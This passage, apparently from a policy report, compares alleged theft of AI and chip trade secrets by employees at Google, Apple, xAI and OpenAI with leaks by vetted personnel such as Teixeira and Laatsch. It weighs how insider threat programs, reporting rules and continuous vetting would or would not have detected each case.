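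Zhisuan's registration in October 2023 presents a similar problem. China's public company register normally lists a firm's legal representative and shareholders, so a search of it could have linked Ding to the business a month before the article did. But as far as DCSA has explained, the "public records" it checks are domestic ones, of the sort that reveal a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. There is no indication that DCSA searches Chinese company registers for the names of American clearance holders. A commercial investigator could do so, at some expense, for a few people in sensitive jobs.

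After either discovery, Google could have suspended Ding's access before he uploaded more files on December 2, and the FBI could have searched his accounts before he copied the stolen documents to his computer. But neither discovery would have prevented the main theft, which had ended in May. Investigators also could not have collected the earliest evidence under SEAD 5, because Ding's messages with the recruiter, which began in August 2020, were private.

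### Debt and crime leave records, but ambition may not

The seven categories are suited to detecting people who may have become unreliable or easy to bribe, because they reveal arrests, unpaid debts, foreclosures and suspicious transfers. Officials can often help someone with such a problem before it gets worse, and finding it years earlier is an improvement on the old system.

Ding, by contrast, was a well-paid engineer who wanted a more senior job and then a company of his own. Judge Chhabria found that he had uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and the company he was forming. A person with that motive can have no debts, no arrests and an excellent credit score, and most people with it change jobs rather than steal.

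*The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring* (Kyzer, 2026), a commentary, warns that foreign adversaries use résumés, recruiting and professional relationships to seek sensitive information. It also urges agencies to address this without making it harder to recruit the people they need. The warning fits Ding's case only in part, because the judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. A vetting system that looked for recruiters acting for a foreign government could therefore have missed a recruiter with no government ties.

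More data would help only if it covered the relevant conduct. Commercial payroll databases can reveal a second job at another American employer, but a start-up in Beijing has no reason to report to them. The full version of continuous vetting will add information from agencies themselves, and the job-board article gives monitoring of computer use as an example. Such monitoring is much more relevant to Ding, who copied files from a work laptop. But those records come from the employer, and Google had a record of the uploads all along.

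The government asks about second jobs and foreign business in the questionnaire that people with security clearances now update every five years. If Ding had filled one in when Google hired him in 2019, his next update would have been due in 2024, after he had resigned.

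## Other cases of alleged AI theft by employees

Ding copied files for a year before Google noticed, and he had no known debts or arrests. Other thieves might be less patient or have more revealing pasts. Since 2018, at least six other cases have involved employees accused of taking AI or closely related technology from American companies. One of the accused has pleaded guilty, and one case is a civil suit between a company and its former engineer. Most of what follows is allegation.

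### Apple's self-driving car

Apple spent years developing a self-driving car, which needs AI to interpret its sensor data. Most Apple employees were not allowed to know the project's details. Federal prosecutors charged three of its engineers with stealing trade secrets, one each in 2018, 2019 and 2023.

Xiaolang Zhang joined Apple in December 2015 and worked on circuit boards that process sensor data. According to the FBI's criminal complaint, he took paternity leave in April 2018 and visited China. On April 30 he told his supervisor that he was resigning to be near his sick mother in China and planned to work for XMotors, a Chinese electric car company. The supervisor found him evasive and alerted Apple's security staff, who found that his network activity had risen steeply in the days before the meeting. Camera footage showed that he had also come in on the evening of April 28 and left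 with equipment. Agents arrested Zhang in July at San Jose airport as he was about to fly to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison.

Jizhong Chen, a hardware engineer, had been at Apple for about seven months when a colleague saw him taking photographs in the project's workspace in January 2019. The colleague told Apple's security staff. According to the complaint, the staff found more than 2,000 confidential files on Chen's personal hard drive and learned that he had applied for a job at a Chinese company developing self-driving cars. The FBI arrested him shortly before he was due to fly to China, a trip he said was to visit his sick father. It is unclear whether or how his case ended.

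Weibao Wang worked on the project's software from March 2016 to April 2018. His indictment alleges that in November 2017 he agreed to join the American subsidiary of a Chinese company developing self-driving cars, then waited more than four months to tell Apple he was leaving. In May 2018, Apple reviewed its access logs and found that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days there. When agents searched his home that June, he told them he had no plans to travel, but he flew to China the same night. Prosecutors announced charges five years later.

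Of the three cases, Zhang's comes closest to showing that a duty to disclose can work. He told his supervisor where he was going to work, and the conversation led to the search of his records. But he spoke only after he had copied the files. Wang had a job offer months before he left and didn't disclose it. SEAD 3 might not have covered the offer, because it's debatable whether a job with the American subsidiary of a foreign company counts as foreign business.

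### Google's phone chips and the trip to Iran

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers on charges of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, according to *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Samaneh Ghandali and her sister Soroor worked at Google and later moved to another company. Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked at a third. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that Samaneh was a hardware engineer at Google, that Soroor was an intern there, and that Khosravi had applied to Google several times without being hired.

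Prosecutors allege that Samaneh sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside communications platform that were named after each of the three, and that Soroor also sent files to the platform. They allege that the group then copied trade secrets to personal devices and to work computers at the other two companies.

In August 2023 Google's security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and Google cut off her access. She signed an affidavit that she had not shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, which prosecutors say was false. According to the indictment, she and Khosravi then looked up how to delete messages and how long a phone company keeps them. They also changed their method, and over several months photographed hundreds of computer screens showing confidential information from Google and from Khosravi's employer. On the night before the couple flew to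 Iran in December 2023, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen. A device linked to her opened the photographs while she was in Iran.

The case has only a weak connection to AI. The secrets concerned Tensor, the processor in Google's Pixel phones, and prosecutors say they relate to processor security and cryptography. Tensor runs AI features on the phone, but it is a different product from the tensor processing units in Google's data centers, which Ding's documents described. The case is still worth comparing with the others because it involved the same employer as Ding's case, in the same year.

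Google's monitoring did better here than it did with Ding. One possible reason is that the earlier transfers, which the indictment contrasts with the later photographs, were of complete documents, which would have kept the identifying details that Ding's pasted notes lacked. A spokesperson said Google had alerted law enforcement immediately after discovering the incident, according to The Hacker News (2026). But if the allegations are true, the alert did not end the theft. Monitoring cannot detect someone photographing a screen with a phone, and Google had no control over files already on personal devices.

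The clearance system might have helped at that point, because a person's clearance record follows them from one employer to the next, while an ordinary technology company has no comparable way to warn the next employer. If all three companies had been cleared contractors and Samaneh had held a clearance, Google would have had to report her transfers to the government as adverse information, even after she left. The government could then have reviewed her clearance before she gained access to another company's secrets. It might also have looked at her husband's clearance, though the reporting rules would not have required his employer to check his files.

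Prosecutors charged the three with trade secret theft and obstruction of justice, not economic espionage. They allege that the defendants took data to Iran, but in their announcement they do not accuse anyone in the Iranian government of receiving it. The defendants are presumed innocent.

### xAI's suit against a former engineer

Xuechen Li joined Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He had access to "the entirety of xAI's technology stack," according to the complaint xAI filed on August 28, 2025, as quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land. The company accuses him of copying confidential information about its chatbot, Grok, to personal storage on July 25, three days before he resigned to join OpenAI.

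According to Particle.news' *xAI Sues Ex-Engineer Over Alleged Grok Trade‑Secret Theft Linked to OpenAI Job*, Li also sold about $7 million of xAI stock on the day he allegedly copied the files, and on August 14 he admitted taking company files. xAI therefore discovered the alleged copying within 20 days. It is unclear what first made the company suspicious.

This is a civil suit, so xAI does not have to meet the criminal standard of proof and Li does not face prison in it. xAI also sued OpenAI, but a federal judge dismissed that case without leave to amend on June 15, 2026, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* (2025). Judge Lin considered it routine for an employer to ask a recruit about past projects, and thought a different ruling could expose employers to liability "any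 time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*). She did not decide whether Li took anything.

Li is a Chinese national, according to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, but the alleged destination of the files was an American competitor. The clearance system's reporting rules, SEAD 3, do not require people to report a job offer from another American company. Their Top Secret rule on unusual gains might cover a $7 million stock sale, but such a sale may not be unusual at a successful AI company, and the report could have arrived after the alleged theft.

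### The recorder at OpenAI

In the most recent case, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about September 30, 2026, in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and in a USB port on the back of a television. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that the recorder was installed on about September 28 and that executives often used the room to discuss highly confidential research, product plans and dealings with the government. Security cameras had recorded an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there.

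Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. He was on the product team, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. On October 9, OpenAI fired him and the FBI arrested him. He faces one charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept speech. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He pleaded not guilty on November 6.

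The charge does not require prosecutors to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets or that Alfozan meant to help a foreign state. Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case, has set Alfozan's trial for January 20, 2027, and OpenAI has reported no sign of stolen source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that prosecutors arguing over bail also said they found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's computer. They said the files include dozens of recordings made at OpenAI "throughout September 2026," many of which may discuss trade secrets. If that is right, the recording began weeks before September 28, and OpenAI took longer to discover it than the dates for the one device suggest. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI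 employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, reports that prosecutors also accuse Alfozan of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential files.

A member of the Saudi royal family was in frequent contact with Alfozan on WhatsApp through 2025 and 2026 and tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, according to a court filing described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026) reports that he had at least two Saudi bank accounts and that he and his family held one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for October 12. CNBC has described him as a venture partner in a Saudi investment firm, though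 it is unclear when he took that role.

The defense has an innocent explanation for much of this. Alfozan's lawyers say he bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation, for the family to spend about two months of paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years, had been a permanent resident since 2020 and was due for a citizenship interview in November. After the arrest, a Saudi military official booked new tickets for Alfozan's wife and son. Prosecutors treat this as a sign of government support, while the defense says the official is the wife's brother-in-law.

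The ticket purchase is weak evidence that Alfozan planned to leave for good, since someone planning a long family visit would also buy tickets early. The recordings are harder to explain innocently, if prosecutors can show that he made them. Prosecutors say he used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to research how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

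On November 24 Judge Alex Tse, who had ordered Alfozan held in October, agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse said a case limited to intercepting speech did not justify keeping Alfozan in jail, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he added. The defense said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade secret theft or of work for the Saudi government. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete.

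A cleared engineer in Alfozan's position might have had to report a continuing friendship with a member of a foreign royal family at any level of clearance, although the exemption for professional dealings could cover talk about a job. At the Top Secret level, the engineer would also have had to report the foreign bank accounts and a role in a foreign investment firm. These reports would have depended on the engineer's honesty. The cameras recorded Alfozan without his cooperation, but the footage seems to have become important only after staff found the recorder.

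### The seven cases compared

The table covers Ding and the six other cases. Its last three columns show what each mechanism could have revealed before the company discovered the alleged theft, if the person had held a clearance under today's rules. These entries are based on a hypothetical insider threat program that looked at all the records the company had, which is more than the NISPOM requires. "Would have shown something" means only that a sign existed, and someone might still have missed it or judged it harmless.

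| Person, job and status | What was taken, and foreign tie | First signal, and delay after first taking | Insider threat program | Reporting rules | Continuous vetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding: Google software engineer, hired 2019; convicted of theft, appealing | Documents on AI chips and data centers; start-ups in China | Tip from outside; 19 months | Would have shown something: transfer logs | Only if he had told the truth | Would have shown something: a trip to China, after the first upload |
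| Zhang: Apple hardware engineer, hired 2015; pleaded guilty | Files and equipment; job at a Chinese car company | His resignation; probably days or weeks | Would have shown something: network logs, camera footage | Only if he had told the truth sooner | Would have shown something: a trip to China, around the time of the copying |
| Chen: Apple hardware engineer, hired 2018; charged, outcome unclear | Files and photographs; application to a Chinese car company | A colleague; at most about seven months | Would have shown something: the colleague's report | Would have shown something: the colleague's report | Nothing to show |
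| Wang: Apple software engineer, 2016–2018; charged, left for China | Project data; job with a Chinese company's US subsidiary | Log review after he left; probably weeks | Would have shown something: access logs | Only if he had told the truth | Nothing to show |
| The Ghandalis and Khosravi: two at Google, one elsewhere, dates unclear; indicted | Phone chip files; data allegedly taken to Iran | Google's security systems; unknown | Would have shown something: transfer logs | Only if they had told the truth | Nothing to show until the trip to Iran, after Google's discovery |
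| Li: xAI engineer, 2024–2025; civil suit | Files on Grok; no foreign recipient alleged | Unclear; at most 20 days | Unclear | Only if he had told the truth, and only about the stock sale | Nothing to show |
| Alfozan: OpenAI engineer, 2025–2026; pleaded not guilty | Recordings of meetings; alleged job talks with a Saudi royal | Staff found the recorder; two days, or several weeks if earlier recordings are his | Would have shown something: camera footage | Only if he had told the truth | Nothing to show |

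"Nothing to show" rests on what is public, which does not include anyone's credit report.

### How the cases came to light

Network monitoring provided the first effective signal only in Samaneh Ghandali's case. It also produced an alert about Ding, but Google accepted his explanation, and the tip from outside exposed him. People also provided the first effective signal against Chen. Staff found the recorder at OpenAI, but it is unclear whether they were searching for devices or came across it by chance. Apple caught Zhang and Wang because they left. Li's case also surfaced within weeks of a resignation, but it can't be counted with theirs because what alerted xAI is unknown.

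The count understates how useful network monitoring was. In Zhang's and Wang's cases, the logs already contained the evidence, and their resignations prompted Apple to check them. Ding's logs were just as useful once Google looked. A company doesn't need a clearance system to check the recent transfers of everyone who resigns from a sensitive job. Such a check would be well suited to catching people who copy files in their last days, as Wang allegedly did. It would have come far too late to prevent Ding's theft, but Google might have recovered the files before he used them.

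Physical access and photography are a more serious gap. Chen allegedly photographed a workspace, Samaneh Ghandali and Khosravi photographed screens, and Alfozan is accused of recording speech and photographing files. Software that monitors files leaving a network would not directly detect any of these acts. A colleague or a camera might, but only if someone notices. The insider threat program is supposed to combine such reports with computer records. Chen's case shows this can work on a small scale, since one colleague's report led Apple to thousands of files.

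The column for the reporting rules is less encouraging. In six of the seven cases, the employee was the main source of anything reportable. The exception is Chen's case, in which a colleague spoke up even though no federal rule required it at that company. The case of the Ghandalis and Khosravi shows another limit of relying on people close to a suspect, because the people who knew most were a sister and a husband who, prosecutors say, were part of the scheme.

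### What official records contained beforehand

No one in the seven cases is known to have had a criminal record, serious debts or any other warning sign in American government or financial records before they first took company material. The closest to a warning sign is Zhang's visit to China in April 2018, which may have begun before he started copying files. He was a new father visiting family, so the trip would have looked ordinary either way. Ding's long stay in China came after his first upload, and the couple's trip to Iran came four months after Google cut off Samaneh's access.

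Alfozan was applying for citizenship, which involves a criminal background check, and officials had scheduled his interview. That check is narrower than vetting for a clearance and wasn't designed to find thieves, so his progress doesn't show that fuller vetting would have missed him. But no public evidence suggests there was anything alarming in his past.

Most of the accused had found or were seeking other work. Zhang and Wang had each chosen a new employer, Chen had applied to one, Li was leaving for OpenAI, and Ding was first looking for a job and then founding a company. Prosecutors say a Saudi contact was recruiting Alfozan. Continuous vetting is poorly suited to detecting such plans, as Ding's case showed.

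### What so few cases cannot show

These cases are not a random sample of thefts, because the table omits employees who copied files and were never caught. There is no way to know how many there are. If most of them photographed screens and told nobody, network monitoring and tips would both catch a smaller share of thefts than these cases suggest.

The table also omits thefts that companies stopped early and handled privately. When software blocks an upload, or a manager confronts an employee who then returns the files, the company may fire the employee or just give a warning. It has little reason to call the FBI or tell competitors that its secrets nearly got out. The table may therefore underrate the controls that work best, because thefts stopped early are less likely to become court cases.

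Federal prosecutors also choose which cases to bring, and a foreign connection makes a case more attractive to them. Every criminal case in the table involves an alleged foreign tie, while the one dispute with no alleged foreign recipient is a civil suit. That pattern could reflect engineers' behavior, prosecutors' priorities, or both. Chhabria suspected that prosecutors' priorities influenced Ding's case. The cases are therefore not evidence that engineers from China, Iran or Saudi Arabia steal more often than their colleagues.

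Even without these biases, seven cases are too few to support percentages. If they were a random sample and none of the thieves had a warning sign in official records beforehand, the share of all such thieves with one could still be as high as about 35 percent, by the usual 95 percent standard. Seven cases therefore could not show whether continuous vetting is useless against this kind of theft or could give early warning of a third of it.

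Apple and Google account for five of the seven cases, and three of those five concern a single car project. Only the cases at xAI and OpenAI involve companies whose main business is building large AI models, and neither has gone to trial. No one in the table has been publicly accused of taking a model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy of it. Someone trying to steal weights might behave quite differently from an engineer collecting documents for a new job.

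None of the accused is known to have held a security clearance either. The table can suggest what clearance checks might have found about them, but not whether the prospect of those checks would have deterred them from theft, or whether people who have passed such checks steal less often.

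## Thefts by people who had been vetted

Four other cases test vetting more directly than those seven, because the defendants worked for the military, an intelligence agency or companies that supply them. Jack Teixeira, a member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted classified intelligence in a Discord chat group. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division, tried to give classified information to a foreign government. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, the defense contractor L3Harris's hacking-tools unit, and sold some of its tools to a Russian broker. Chenguang Gong copied missile-detection designs from a research company in California. All four pleaded guilty.

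Official sources confirm that Teixeira and Laatsch held US clearances, but not that Williams or Gong did, so the latter two cases can't be counted as failures of personnel vetting. Williams's case tests a cleared company's own controls, and Gong's shows what vetting might have found.

| Person | US clearance | First known act | What exposed him | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teixeira | Top Secret | February 2022 | The documents spread online | About 14 months |
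| Laatsch | Top Secret | March 2025 | A tip to the FBI | Less than a month |
| Williams | Not established | April 2022 | The FBI learned that a foreign broker had the tools | About 30 months, and 10 more to identify him |
| Gong | Not established | March 2023 | His employer checked his network activity after he resigned | Two to four weeks |

### Four warnings about Teixeira

Teixeira maintained computers at an Air National Guard base. He received his Top Secret clearance in June 2021, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), and the FBI believes he began posting classified information as early as February 2022. At first he typed paragraphs in his own words. Around January 2023 he started taking documents home, photographing them and posting the pictures.

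His colleagues noticed something wrong months before his arrest in April 2023. In July or August 2022, someone saw him reading intelligence on Top Secret websites, which he did not need to do to maintain the system. On September 15, a colleague saw him doing it again and writing on a sticky note. He was told to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he shredded it. On October 25, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and seemed to cite classified information he had no reason to know. On January 30, 2023, after he had twice been ordered to stop, a colleague caught him reading intelligence again.

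Members of his unit wrote internal memos about the last three incidents. Security officials heard nothing until after the fourth incident, when they received only "a substantially minimized version" without the memos. The Inspector General concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had intentionally failed to do so. Some unit members feared that security officials might "overreact". The Air National Guard took action against 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*.

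Teixeira's colleagues recognized the evidence and wrote it down, whereas no one is known to have noticed anything comparable about Ding. The evidence still did not reach the people who could have cut off Teixeira's access, partly because of confusing rules. The Air Force Inspector General found that guidance on reporting was inconsistent, so some people thought telling a supervisor was enough. Supervisors had a reason to handle problems informally, because formally disciplining someone with Teixeira's status required coordinating with another unit at a base in Maryland.

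Even the first incident came about five months after Teixeira's first post, so prompt reporting could not have prevented the leak. The Inspector General estimated that it could have shortened the leak by several months. Teixeira did not begin posting the photographs until around January, so a full report in September could have stopped him before he posted any of them.

DCSA's background investigation had also found some negative information about Teixeira, which officials weighed against the rest of his record before granting the clearance. They told his unit the result but not the details. The Inspector General thought that there had been grounds for enhanced monitoring, and that the unit might have acted faster if it had known. Contractors make a similar complaint about continuous vetting alerts. But most people who get a clearance despite negative information never leak anything, and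 if the details were shared, their supervisors would know about them for years.

Teixeira was probably under continuous vetting for the whole period, like the Defense Department's other clearance holders. The Inspector General's summary does not mention an alert. None of the seven kinds of record that DCSA checks would show that a technician was reading intelligence reports on a night shift.

His workplace should have been better at noticing, since federal agencies must monitor what users do on classified networks. But the Inspector General found no controls to monitor what people printed, and night crews could work alone for hours. In group discussions with 199 members of the wing, 80 percent said security training was ineffective.

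### An insider threat specialist

Laatsch joined the Defense Intelligence Agency as a civilian in 2019 and held a Top Secret clearance, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information*. He also had access to special access programs, which restrict information further, JNS reported. *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made* (Anderson, 2025) reports that his job was to enable monitoring of users of the agency's systems, including employees under secret investigation.

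ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* reported that in March 2025 Laatsch sent an email that criticized the Trump administration and offered classified information to a "friendly foreign government". The FBI received a tip that month and began an undercover operation. Laatsch copied classified intelligence at work and gave it to an agent he believed was a foreign representative. The FBI arrested him on May 29 after he left material at an agreed location, and he pleaded guilty in August 2026.

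He exposed himself by making an offer that reached the FBI. Neither the clearance process nor his own division is publicly credited with exposing him. The FBI then controlled the exchange, which made this the most successful of the four responses. The same response would not have helped against someone who kept quiet about his plans or chose a recipient that welcomed them.

His knowledge of the agency's monitoring did not deter him, and may even have made him confident that he could get around it. Every insider threat program has this weakness, because the people who run it know which actions it records. Many people do this work, so one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

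### The manager who oversaw the inquiry

Williams stole from a "US cleared defense contractor", according to a Justice Department statement reported by Insurance Journal (2025). The company therefore had to run an insider threat program. It is less certain whether Williams held a clearance. He is an Australian citizen, and non-citizens normally cannot get a US clearance. He once worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, which declined to say whether he still held a clearance, according to The Nightly's *Peter Williams*. Australia had very probably vetted him at some point, since his work there included testing technology for classified networks.

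He may not have needed a clearance to access the tools he took. His lawyer said they were commercial products, not classified government ones, according to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day. The tools were exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into phones and computers, and Trenchant sold them only to the US government and selected allies. The case is therefore closer to a theft of AI trade secrets than a leak of classified documents would be, because a foreign government could badly want the tools even if they were unclassified.

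Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied the code to a portable drive at the company's offices in Sydney and Washington, moved it to a personal computer and removed anything that identified him or his employer, according to Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*. He then sent it to the broker through encrypted channels. There is no public report that the copying triggered an alarm. Williams had "super user" access and could view all activity and logs on the network, so he was well placed to know what the company could see.

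The FBI told Trenchant in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its products. Williams became general manager the same month, and the company had him oversee the employee who ran its internal inquiry. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected a device to the internet. In February 2025 Williams told a developer on a video call that the company was suspending him, and it later fired him. Colleagues told the developer that the company suspected him of stealing exploits, which he denied. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while a subordinate took the blame for Williams's conduct.

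In June 2025, while the FBI was investigating, Williams agreed to sell another tool for $500,000. He sent it days before an interview in which he explained to agents how an insider could have stolen the code. On August 6, agents showed him his contracts with the broker and records of the payments, and he confessed.

A company's insider threat program works poorly when the insider is in charge. It is unclear whether Williams was ever the senior manager who appoints the program's official, but he had enough authority to supervise an investigation of his own crime. Only an outside body could easily have avoided this problem, and one eventually did. The company's duty to report suspected espionage to the FBI matters most in such a case, although here the FBI knew before the company did.

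Williams had a large illicit income that reached American banks, which Ding seems to have lacked. He received at least $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, exchanged it through a service that generally collected no customer information, and deposited the money in accounts in the United States and Australia. He spent about the same amount on vacations, cars, jewelry and the down payment on a $1.5 million house. But prosecutors said he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over the same period. Unexplained wealth is a weak signal in an industry where pay is this high, because a bank or government analyst who saw an executive with that salary buy that house would have had little reason to ask questions.

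The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the company's loss at $35 million, a figure Williams accepted in his plea agreement. He pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft under § 1832. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year for the same crime.

### Missile sensors and talent programs

Gong managed the design of chips for infrared sensors, including some for detecting missile launches from space. HRL Laboratories confirmed to Courthouse News that it was his employer. *United States of America v. Chenguang Gong* (Neyman, 2024), the complaint sworn by an FBI agent, describes Gong's work history at length but does not mention whether he or HRL had a security clearance. Gong had been a US citizen since 2011 and so could have applied for one, but many of his files were labeled "proprietary" or "export controlled",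 neither of which means classified.

Gong started at HRL in late January 2023. On 16 days between March 30 and April 25, he moved more than 3,600 files from his work laptop to three personal storage devices. He had accepted a job at a competitor by April 5 and gave notice on April 14. HRL began monitoring his network activity only after he gave notice, according to WTTL (2024). On April 26 its staff searched his office, found one of the devices and fired him. By February 2024 investigators had not found the other two.

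A check on departing employees caught Gong within two weeks of his notice, though he kept copying files for 11 days after giving it. The same kind of check would have come too late for most of Ding's uploads. HRL forbade employees to connect personal devices to its computers, but the laptop evidently did not block them. Blocking them would have done more to prevent the copying than any study of Gong's past.

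Between 2014 and 2022, Gong applied repeatedly to talent programs run by the Chinese government, often stressing the military value of what he proposed to build. In 2019, while working for the US subsidiary of a foreign defense company, he traveled to China twice for talent program events, and the organizers subsidized both trips. He had a bank account in China and sent an official there a copy of his Chinese passport. He wrote to a recruiter that year that he "took a risk" because he worked for an American military company.

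If Gong had held a Top Secret clearance under today's rules, he would have had to report the passport, the account, the trips and probably the proposed business. Border records showed the trips, so he could not have hidden them safely. The government would have had several reasons to question him years before HRL hired him. None of the seven people in the previous comparison left a similar record before the first known theft.

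Vetting might still have failed to stop Gong. He had kept documents from several earlier employers, so the thefts may have begun before much of this trail existed. His applications, the most revealing part of the trail, were in private email. Travel to China is ordinary for an engineer with parents there, and an engineer willing to lie about other things might lie about the purpose of a trip. In February 2023, Gong told another employer that he was in China caring for his parents while he was working at HRL in California. A payroll database could have exposed that second job.

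The clearance system did affect what happened next. HRL told the competitor about the file transfers, and the competitor fired Gong after about ten days, explaining that as "a cleared government facility" it could not accept the risk. Neyman believed that Gong then went to work at a commercial image sensor company, the one he had earlier deceived about the trip. A federal judge sentenced Gong to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

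### Americans who spied

Four cases can't show how often vetted people steal secrets or spy. To describe the larger pattern, the Defense Department's personnel security research center, PERSEREC, has collected public information about Americans who spied. Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for the center, covers 173 people who spied between 1947 and 2007. Among those who spied from 1990 on, 63 percent had passed the government's vetting, and the other 37 percent had no clearance for classified information.

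The study started from known spies, and people without access to secrets have much less to sell. A person must usually pass vetting to become a valuable spy, so many of the spies in the study would have had clearances even if the vetting system were excellent. The figure therefore does not mean that vetting is useless, or that a cleared person is more likely to spy than an uncleared one.

About two thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered, so there was often no recruiter for a colleague to notice. Eighty percent received no payment, so automated checks of their financial records could find debt but no money from a foreign government. Neither Teixeira nor Laatsch is known to have had money troubles, and Laatsch cited a political grievance in his email.

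An earlier report for the center, by Herbig and Martin Wiskoff in 2002, found that roughly a quarter of the 150 spies it covered had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before their espionage. This supports checking on people after they are hired, since a background investigation done before hiring can't detect later crises. But a personal crisis is a very weak warning sign, because many cleared people divorce or lose a parent in any year, and about three quarters of the spies had no such crisis on record.

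Williams might fit this group. He told the court that he had suffered from anxiety and depression since early 2020, two years before his first sale, and his wife described serious burnout. Prosecutors said he simply wanted more money and a bigger house. Williams and his wife were asking for a shorter sentence, which is a reason to discount their letters, but both accounts could be true.

Since Herbig's study, long vetting at the highest level has not prevented every such crime. A State Department employee with a Top Secret clearance received 48 months in prison for conspiring to collect and transmit defense information to people he thought worked for China, according to the Justice Department's *Department of State Employee Sentenced for Transmitting National Defense Information*.

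### Whether continuous checks find spies sooner

There seems to be no published study of whether continuous vetting helps discover spies or thieves sooner. DCSA has estimated that it reveals problems three to seven years earlier, but those estimates cover problem behavior in general, most of which is unrelated to theft.

It would be hard to study whether continuous vetting catches spies sooner. The obvious method is to compare how long spies operated before being caught, before and after October 2021, when the Defense Department finished enrolling its clearance holders in continuous vetting. But anyone who began after that date and has already been caught must have lasted about five years or less. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off for more than twenty years before his arrest in 2001. If someone like him started in 2022, the case might not be counted until the 2040s.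 Recent spies would therefore seem to have been caught quickly even if continuous vetting had changed nothing.

Arrests would make a better test. Because DCSA is enrolling contractors' employees in the FBI's fingerprint service in stages, researchers could compare how quickly the government learns of arrests among employees already enrolled and those still waiting. This would show whether enrollment helps the government learn of arrests sooner, but not whether learning of them sooner prevents theft. There are too few spies to measure that directly.

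### The successes that nobody sees

Defenders of vetting can reasonably reply that its failures are easier to see than its successes. Failures end up in court, where journalists can read about them, but nobody writes about a theft that didn't happen because officials denied someone a clearance or a potential thief decided the risk was too great. The public record could look just as bad under a system that prevented nine thefts in ten.

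The logic is sound, and relying on prosecuted cases may make the comparison even more unfair to vetted people. The government investigates leaks of classified information with far more effort than most companies devote to a departing engineer, so thefts by cleared people may be discovered more often. But some spies with clearances remain undetected, which biases the record the other way. The reply shows that the number of known failures cannot settle whether vetting works, though it is not evidence that vetting has had any successes.

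The best direct evidence would be what happened to people after alerts. DCSA says that some lose their clearances, but the public figures do not show how many lost them because of an alert. The figures on contractors allow a rough upper limit on the share of alerts that lead to a formal case. At the typical rate, contractors' employees would generate nearly 43,000 new actionable alerts a year, while the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals reviewed 1,024 statements of reasons in a year. If all of those had begun with a continuous vetting alert, about one alert in 42 would have led to a formal case. The true share is probably lower, because some of the cases involve new applicants.

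That ceiling leaves out people who resigned after an alert, or whose employers moved them to other work before the government opened a case. Some of those departures may have been real successes. The competitor dismissed Gong outside the formal process, for example, although it acted on a warning from his former employer, not an automated check.

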